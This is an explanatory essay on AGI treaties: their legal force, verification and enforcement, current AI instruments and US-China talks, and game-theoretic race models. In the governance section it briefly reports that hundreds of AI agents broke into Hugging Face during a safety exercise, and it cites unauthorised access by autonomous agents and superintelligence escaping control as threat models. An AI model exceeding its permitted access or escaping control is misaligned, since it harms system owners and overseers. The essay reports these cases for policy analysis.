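# Can treaties on artificial general intelligence be enforced, and when could breaking an agreement to stop an arms race be justified?

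## What would an AGI treaty be, and what makes a treaty binding?

An AGI treaty would be a written agreement, binding under international law, in which states accept limits on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the more powerful systems that might follow it. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. In September 2026, seventeen Democratic senators urged President Donald Trump to seek an AI safety agreement with China that would set common rules for testing advanced systems, and to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Proposals centre on the United States and China because most frontier AI development happens there.

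AGI means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Usage of these terms varies slightly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers written for RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Each contributor chose a definition of AGI, and the editors found that most of the definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range, with some autonomy. "Race" is used even more loosely. Several contributors had in mind a competition for some AGI-enabled weapon that nobody has yet specified, and the editors cite an article that counts five separate AI races between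 the United States and China alone. A treaty would try to stop a fairly specific race, in which states, or companies with their backing, hurry towards AGI or superintelligence because each fears that the other will get there first.

Vague terms are a problem for a treaty because both sides must be able to recognise what they have promised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible legal solution. The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that in time, so the draft relies almost entirely on a presumption that any unauthorised AI development exceeding set limits on computing power is an attempt to build ASI.

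Four members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that text, known as the MIRI draft, and published it in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (ASI) built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft aims to halt progress towards ASI, possibly for decades, until developers can proceed safely. It would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips and restrict some research. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Scher and colleagues state that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, replies that political will for many other policies was also missing until it suddenly appeared, and that the two governments could begin with smaller steps. Signs since then are mixed. VOA's *US, China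 leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump declared in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### How a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the general rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty, and an "accord" or "memorandum" can be one.

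Treaties bind states because states consent to them. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists the ways of consenting, including signature and ratification. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it creates only a limited duty, under Article 18, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The period between signing and ratification matters little for most treaties, but it might matter for an AI pause. A signatory that used those months to finish an enormous training run could end up with the capability the treaty was meant to prevent, and would arguably have breached even the limited duty.

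Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a state may not use its own internal law as an excuse for failing to perform. If China complained of a breach, the United States could not excuse it by saying that Congress had refused to pass the necessary statute.

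China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States signed it in April 1970 but never joined, because the Senate has not consented. The State Department still considers many of its provisions customary international law, according to a statement reproduced in ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). Custom is the general and consistent practice of states acting from a sense of legal obligation, and it binds states without a signature. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a study for the research service of Congress, adds that American courts also use the Convention as a guide to custom, but notes disagreement. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department arms control official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Convention reflects custom in the executive's opinion, while in the Senate's opinion "in important respects it does not". This disagreement could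 matter for the more detailed rules on ending treaties, but it hardly affects Article 26, which the Convention's preamble calls universally recognised.

International law has no one to compel states to keep a treaty. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but both countries can veto them. The MIRI draft would have the same problem, because its Executive Council could act only if both members agreed, including one accused of a violation. Scher and colleagues seem well aware of this, because they have the United States and China each run their own verification and enforcement alongside the common body.

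### Binding, visible, enforceable

Arguments over whether an AGI treaty "would work" tend to merge the questions of whether the promise is legally binding, whether other states can detect a violation, and whether anyone can do anything about it. The answers can differ for the same treaty. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which is binding but has no inspections, and ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. North Korea was bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and other governments could see where its nuclear programme was heading, but it left the treaty and built the bomb.

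A state can be penalised for breaking a promise even when the promise is not legally binding. The United States licenses the sale of some advanced chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, and could stop issuing those licences if China broke a purely political commitment on AI.

The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would fail on all three counts if judged as arms control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other but include no verification or enforcement.

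Mainly, making a treaty legally binding changes what other states may lawfully do after a violation and makes the promise harder for the next government to disown. The drawback is that a careful state constrains itself whether or not its rival does. Because of that worry, R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* advises continuing talks, accepting voluntary norms and avoiding binding commitments altogether. The worry is reasonable, but it is mostly about detecting violations and responding to them. If the United States could reliably do both, the case against signing would be much weaker.

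Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking on military AI would mean prying into a rival's military and economic secrets. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need distinctive facilities that others can observe. Instead of a treaty on AI itself, Vaynman and Volpe would settle for a narrower arrangement in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies enforces standards for telling military systems from civilian ones.

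### The forms an American promise can take

Internationally, the word "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states. In American usage, as Mulligan explains, it means only an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate consent. The president can also make executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without that vote. Some of these rest on ordinary legislation by both houses (congressional-executive agreements) and some on the president's own constitutional powers. Non-binding instruments, or political commitments, create no legal duty but may carry real moral and political pressure to comply.

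| Form | Who must agree in Washington | Binding internationally? | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Yes | Longest-lived on average |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and majorities in both houses | Yes | Shorter-lived on average |
| Sole executive agreement | President | Yes | Depends heavily on the president's successors |
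| Political commitment | President | No | A successor can drop it without breaking international law |

The best evidence on durability comes from *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019), which measures how long American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 stayed on the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. Senate treaties outlasted congressional-executive agreements. In a working version of the study, Nyarko attributes the difference to the political effort a president must make to win the Senate's consent, which signals that the commitment is serious.

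I would not be the only reader to hesitate here, as the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's published reply shows.

 

Koremenos (2019) points out that Nyarko uses how long an agreement lasts as a proxy for its durability. A long life on the State Department's list does not show that anybody complied. Presidents also choose an agreement's form, and may save the Senate route for commitments they already expect to last. It is also unclear how well a result drawn from agreements on every subject applies to arms control. The exit clause may matter as much as the form. Nyarko cites earlier work by Koremenos in which about 70% of a random sample of agreements had withdrawal provisions, and such a provision would give a later president a lawful way out of a Senate treaty too.

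Still, foreign governments seem to care whether an agreement is a full treaty. American allies have at times asked the United States to turn long-standing executive agreements into full treaties, as a sign of lasting commitment. China would have at least as much reason to ask for a full treaty.

The obstacle is that a treaty needs 67 Senate votes if every senator is present, and the seventeen senators who wrote to Trump are about a quarter of that. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, called a treaty a "non-starter" for this reason in an interview with Liron Shapira. He expects a deal directly between Trump and President Xi Jinping after some AI disaster. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also forecasts layered arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty. If these forecasts are right, the United States will most likely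 make the kind of commitment that the next president could most easily abandon.

### Reaching the companies

Private companies build most frontier AI, but they cannot be parties to a treaty between states. A treaty can restrict them only through the governments that have power over them. The MIRI draft therefore has each party promise not to conduct training runs above the limit and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so.

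In the United States, the second promise would probably need an act of Congress. Many treaty provisions are not self-executing, which means that they bind the country internationally but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress legislates. Voluntary pledges do not fill this gap. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies say they "believe" that each "should" adopt certain controls, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that nothing in the accord legally compels them to change their behaviour.

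Even the modest incident channel would first require both governments to have domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Asia Society says neither country has a settled body for judging frontier models. It describes the American evaluation process as voluntary and incomplete, and says several ministries and agencies in China share the field with no clear lead.

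The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, argues that relying on domestic law would put the United States at a disadvantage, because courts and regulators would make American firms more or less obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own side did not. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty. Whether Beijing intends to cheat is hard to establish from outside. The difference in transparency is a more serious problem because it exists even if Beijing has not decided whether to comply. American companies can sue, leak and lobby in public, and foreign governments learn a good deal from watching them, whereas Chinese compliance would be harder to assess. This is a stronger argument for demanding inspections before signing than for never signing.

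### Three ways of breaking an agreement

"Breaking an earlier agreement to stop a race" can describe three quite different acts.

A state might leave an AI agreement because it is failing, even if no one has cheated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of a fixed, permitted size would match one that used 27 times as much computation at the start, and a treaty that capped only computing power would gradually stop protecting anyone. Their draft agreement restricts research partly for this reason. They also foresee leaders having to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The draft allows a state to withdraw on twelve months' notice.

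A state might instead respond to a rival's violation by suspending its own obligations, imposing sanctions or taking stronger measures. It often does this to save the agreement, and the law gives a state injured by a violation rights that a state merely disappointed with the treaty lacks. Such a response depends heavily on proof that the violation happened.

Or a state might override older treaties, on trade or on the use of force, that hinder efforts to stop a race. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, which covers successive treaties on the same subject, limits how far two states can change their obligations by themselves. Suppose the United States and China agree to deny AI chips to every country outside their AI treaty, as the MIRI draft would require. The new treaty prevails between them wherever it conflicts with an older trade treaty. But the trade treaty still governs their obligations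 to a third country that belongs only to that treaty, so cutting off its chips could be a breach unless one of the trade treaty's exceptions applies.

The use of force is even harder to authorize by treaty. Article 30 is subject to Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which Charter obligations prevail over those in any other agreement. The MIRI draft acknowledges a right to conduct narrow military operations against facilities that are developing ASI, if other methods fail. But if the Charter forbids a strike on a third country, that clause would not make the strike lawful, even if the United States and China had both agreed to it.

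## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

Governments have concluded one treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is not yet in force. The other arrangements between states are looser and include United Nations bodies that study and discuss AI, and several promises between the United States and China, one of which does not appear in any written statement. For each arrangement, it matters whether it is binding, what it forbids, who checks compliance and what happens after a violation.

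### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The convention cannot enter into force in 2026, because it must wait at least three months after the fifth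 ratification.

China has not signed the convention. A country that is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the drafting can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it, according to a note by the Council of Europe (2025). If the United States ratified, it could therefore block an invitation to China.

Once in force, the convention would bind its parties, but it would not cover most AGI development. Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests. The European Commission (2025) links the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute, so later amendments to the convention would probably not remove it. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the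 security exemption depends on the activity, not on who carries it out. A private laboratory working for an intelligence agency could presumably rely on it as much as the agency could.

Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could plausibly argue that the convention therefore already covers tests that risk a break-in like the one in 2026. VOA recounts that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise that year. Even if the convention applied, it would require the government to assess and reduce the risk, but not to stop the work.

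Article 16(4) comes closest to a prohibition. It requires each party to assess whether "certain uses" of AI need a moratorium or ban. Each party judges this for itself, and the clause covers only uses of AI, so a state could comply in full while its companies trained ever more capable models.

Parties can also largely choose how they deal with companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine chose the alternative of "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for private companies and national security to limit the convention's effectiveness.

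Each party would report on its own compliance to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Conference could make recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably, but Portfolio notes that it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but, for now, mainly lets governments signal their support for an approach based on human rights. Part of the delay is routine, because ratification often needs a parliament's approval. Governments may also fear that the Conference will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if their competitors don't take on similar duties. If that fear can delay a convention with such wide exemptions, it would be a much bigger obstacle to a treaty that capped AI training.

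### The European Union's fines

The EU could ratify first largely because it already had a detailed law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. For banned uses of AI, the maximum fine is 7% or €35 million. A company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's courts. If a member state fails to apply the AI Act, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties.

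The United States and China could not easily reach an agreement that works like the EU's AI Act. The Act relies on a common legislature and a court with compulsory jurisdiction, which EU members accepted over several decades for reasons unrelated to AI. It also gets much of its force from the size of the European market, so a company that built AGI elsewhere and never offered it in Europe would largely escape regulation under the Act. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt.

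In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* gives the vote as 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution does not oblige the EU or its members to negotiate such an agreement.

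### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report. The report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other interested groups, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules or investigate a state, and both deal only with non-military AI. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

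The panel could still matter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had no power over governments either, but its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the climate convention that states concluded in 1992. Governments are unlikely to accept costly limits on advanced AI while they disagree about how dangerous it is, and a shared scientific assessment might narrow that disagreement.

Governments discuss military AI separately. Since 2014 they have held talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms through protocols. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a result. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding instrument by 2026, and the mandate of the expert group holding the talks ran up to a review conference that November. Any new protocol would take effect only six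 months after twenty states had accepted it, so none on autonomous weapons can be in force yet. Such a protocol would govern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so a state could comply with it fully and still build AGI.

### The United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start government talks on AI, which China confirmed (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The first session took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). This was the first session under Trump, but the Biden administration had held a round in Geneva in 2024.

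The September summit produced two political commitments, neither of which forbids anything. The governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue's name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

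It is unclear which incidents would require a message. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify under Triolo's description if it crossed from one country to the other, but it might well not cause enough harm to qualify under Chan's. In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

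It is less clear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government appears to have published the results of a separate dialogue session. If the round never took place, neither government has a legal complaint against the other.

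Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. At most, the two leaders have agreed to reach an agreement later. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

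Bessent described a more specific result to the broadcaster CNBC, saying the two leaders had agreed to keep humans "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese version is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's sentence does not mention military decisions, and it describes something Xi urged rather than something both leaders accepted.

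An unwritten promise can bind a state, and Article 3 of the Vienna Convention preserves whatever legal force such promises have. But the two governments must have intended to create a legal obligation, and nothing public suggests that they did. A violation would also be hard to prove because the only public account of the terms is one side's summary in an interview. By contrast, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

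Bessent's wording also has gaps. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations in a few seconds is "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so neither country would have to slow AI development.

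### Where the two governments stand on binding limits

The United States opposes international regulation of AI, at least in public. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" and, VOA reported, "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Opposing globalist regulation leaves room for a deal with China alone, but opposing all control, taken literally, would rule out any binding limits. Trump also described AI as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching.

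The announcement of joint guardrails on 20 November suggests that Trump would at least consider a deal with China. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. At home the administration has relied on the voluntary White House Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Homeland Security News Wire.

The United States is more willing to make agreements that protect its lead. In November 2026, it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom. According to VOA, the signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration may slow countries outside the group, but it does not limit what its signatories can build.

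China's official position is friendlier to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for keeping AI under human control, testing it based on levels of risk, and holding talks within the UN on an international body to govern it. In July 2025 China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called in Shenzhen for China and the US to coordinate against AI's safety risks.

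None of these proposals includes a cap on computing power or on what AI systems may be capable of. They also emphasize access. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the supply-chain declaration, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Beijing might therefore accept a treaty that limited China and the United States equally, but it would probably resist one that also kept American chip controls in place. China's support for global governance is not yet strong evidence that it would accept a burdensome limit, because nobody able to conclude such a treaty has offered it one.

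### Does anything in force limit AGI?

| Instrument | Binding? | What it forbids | Who checks | After a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | No specific technology or use | Parties report to a Conference | Recommendations and friendly settlement |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Certain uses; offering the most powerful models without managing their risks | European Commission and national authorities | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
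| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Nothing | Nobody | No agreed consequence |
| US-China understanding on human control | Probably not | Autonomous "major military actions", by Bessent's account | Nobody | No agreed consequence |

No international agreement in force limits the development of AGI. The AI Act comes closest, since it is binding and carries penalties, but a company that managed the risks as the Act requires could lawfully develop AGI and sell it in Europe. American export controls are the most direct restriction on a rival's AI development. Washington tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting by limiting remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected to the new rules, which do not limit what American companies may build.

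## Why might states race when all would rather not?

No law or treaty in force prevents a race to AGI, and governments might race even if none of them wants to. Each may prefer that everyone slow down but still expect to do better if it speeds up. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard versions of this problem, and a treaty would serve a different purpose in each.

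### Two kinds of race

The better-known version is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose states A and B each choose to hold back or race. The numbers below are invented and show only how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain B would hold back.

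The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. It differs only in that the 5 and the 3 are swapped, so winning alone is worth less than shared restraint.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by holding back if B does too. But if A expects B to race, it will also race, so both mutual restraint and mutual racing can last. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. If A lost 5 points by being the only one to hold back, instead of getting nothing, it would need to be more than 75% confident that B would hold back.

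In a stag hunt, a treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other will cooperate, while in a prisoner's dilemma it has to make cheating less rewarding or more dangerous. Which game the United States and China are in depends largely on what their leaders think winning alone would be worth. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, takes from a Reuters report, fits a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape its makers' control, as the MIRI draft predicts, is closer to seeing a stag hunt. The two governments may disagree about which game they are in. If one of them sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and the other, knowing this, will probably race too.

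### Why repetition helps, and when it stops helping

States usually decide repeatedly, over many years, whether to keep a treaty, which can make cooperation rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. T is the payoff for cheating on a cooperator (5 in the first table), R is the payoff for mutual restraint (3) and P is the payoff for mutual racing (1). The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state gives to the next round relative to this one, from 0 (it ignores the future) to 1 (it values the future as much as the present).

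Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Here the minimum δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A state that values next year at least half as much as this year has reason to keep its promise. If the other side needs two rounds to notice cheating, δ² must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71.

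All this depends on the victim still being able to retaliate. AGI might change that if the first state to build it could disable its rival's weapons or gain a lead its rival could never close. For a fairly patient state, with a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30 and cheating followed by retaliation is worth 14. But cheating that produced a permanent win, worth 5 in every round, would be worth 50 in total. Cheating would then be the better choice whenever the chance of such a win exceeded about 44%. Extra patience hardly helps, because a more patient state also values a permanent win more. With these payoffs, the threshold stays below 50% however patient the state is.

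Nobody knows whether the first AGI would be decisive in this sense. A lead of a few months might disappear quickly if rivals could copy the system or build their own. But a government that believes the first AGI would be decisive has the same incentive to cheat whether or not it is right.

### When does cheating pay?

A treaty's designers need a condition that they can apply to a single decision to cheat. Let G be what a state gains by cheating successfully, compared with complying. Let S be what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance that they catch it in time. Cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pS on average, so a self-interested state complies if

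p ≥ G/(G + S).

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats and is not caught in time, and loses 10 if it is. The chance of being caught in time must then be at least 50% to deter it. Raising the loss to 40 lowers the required chance to 20%. But if the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 40, the required chance is about 96%, which is more than most inspectors could promise. Timing matters because a state that already has a decisive capability may be able to ignore any penalty. Inspections raise the chance of catching a cheater in time and sanctions raise the loss, but the gain depends on what leaders believe about the technology.

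Suppose AGI is a prize worth 10, but there is a chance c that its makers lose control of it and suffer a loss of 100 instead. Then G, the gain from cheating, is 10(1 − c) − 100c, or 10 − 110c, which is negative when c is above 1/11, about 9%. A state that believed the risk was that high would have no reason to cheat, even if nobody could catch it. At c = 5%, G falls to 4.5, and if getting caught means a loss of 10, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating drops from 50% to about 31%. Persuading a government that the danger is real can therefore reduce the amount of inspection needed.

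A serious weakness of this reasoning is that it assumes a state avoids the danger by holding back. If its rival will build AGI anyway, with the same chance of losing control, holding back only decides who owns the dangerous system. Many governments would rather own it themselves. Belief in danger then turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side still needs to know that the other has stopped.

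Governments may also think the danger depends on who builds AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls it "fundamentally the wrong way" to imagine AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers work. That is surely true up to a point, but if Washington and Beijing each trust their own developers and distrust the other's, greater fear of AI gives both another reason to finish first.

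### "Racing to the precipice"

In the best-known formal model of this problem, competitors can give up safety for speed. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

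The model also includes "enmity", e, which is how much a team minds losing to another. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds and 0 after a disaster. So a team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by a margin Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. The follower's expected payoff is then equal to the level it chose, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It therefore prefers to undercut the leader whenever es is greater than Δ, so the most safety the leader can choose without being undercut is Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1.

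With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Reducing enmity can therefore improve safety as much as increasing the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also increased when teams knew more about where they stood in the race, because teams that know they are nearly level have a reason to cut corners that they would lack if they were guessing.

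That last result is a problem for arms control, which depends on states knowing more about each other, but later work has qualified it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that actors compete less when they discover a wide gap between themselves and their rivals, and harder when they discover a narrow one. It also finds that races are usually at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of victory. According to *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of this research, public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages. The summary includes a caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

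The warning is fair, because nobody in the 2013 model can sign a treaty, inspect a laboratory or punish a team for cutting corners. The model explains why a race could be dangerous even when every competitor fears a disaster, but its percentages are not forecasts. The research on information suggests that inspections revealing how close two rivals are could increase the danger if the treaty has no means of stopping one that then decides to speed up.

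### Fear and revenue

The pressures on real governments and companies resemble those in the models, with some complications. One pressure is military, because advanced AI is already useful for attacking computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite this as a reason to doubt that an adversary would accept meaningful rules.

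Officials in Beijing draw a similar lesson about the United States. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September that "certain nations and organizations" could now find vulnerabilities rapidly and at scale, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes each government as worried that the other will use AI models against its networks. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to the other, and it can lead to a race even if neither plans an attack.

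Within the race between states, companies are also racing each other for commercial advantage. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds a model back, its rivals may win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, so its safety depends partly on its least careful competitor.

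In July 2026, 1,224 people working at frontier AI companies also warned of this problem, in a letter saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In a prisoner's dilemma, people who sincerely want restraint would still keep working on AI while calling for it, though this makes them easy to accuse of hypocrisy.

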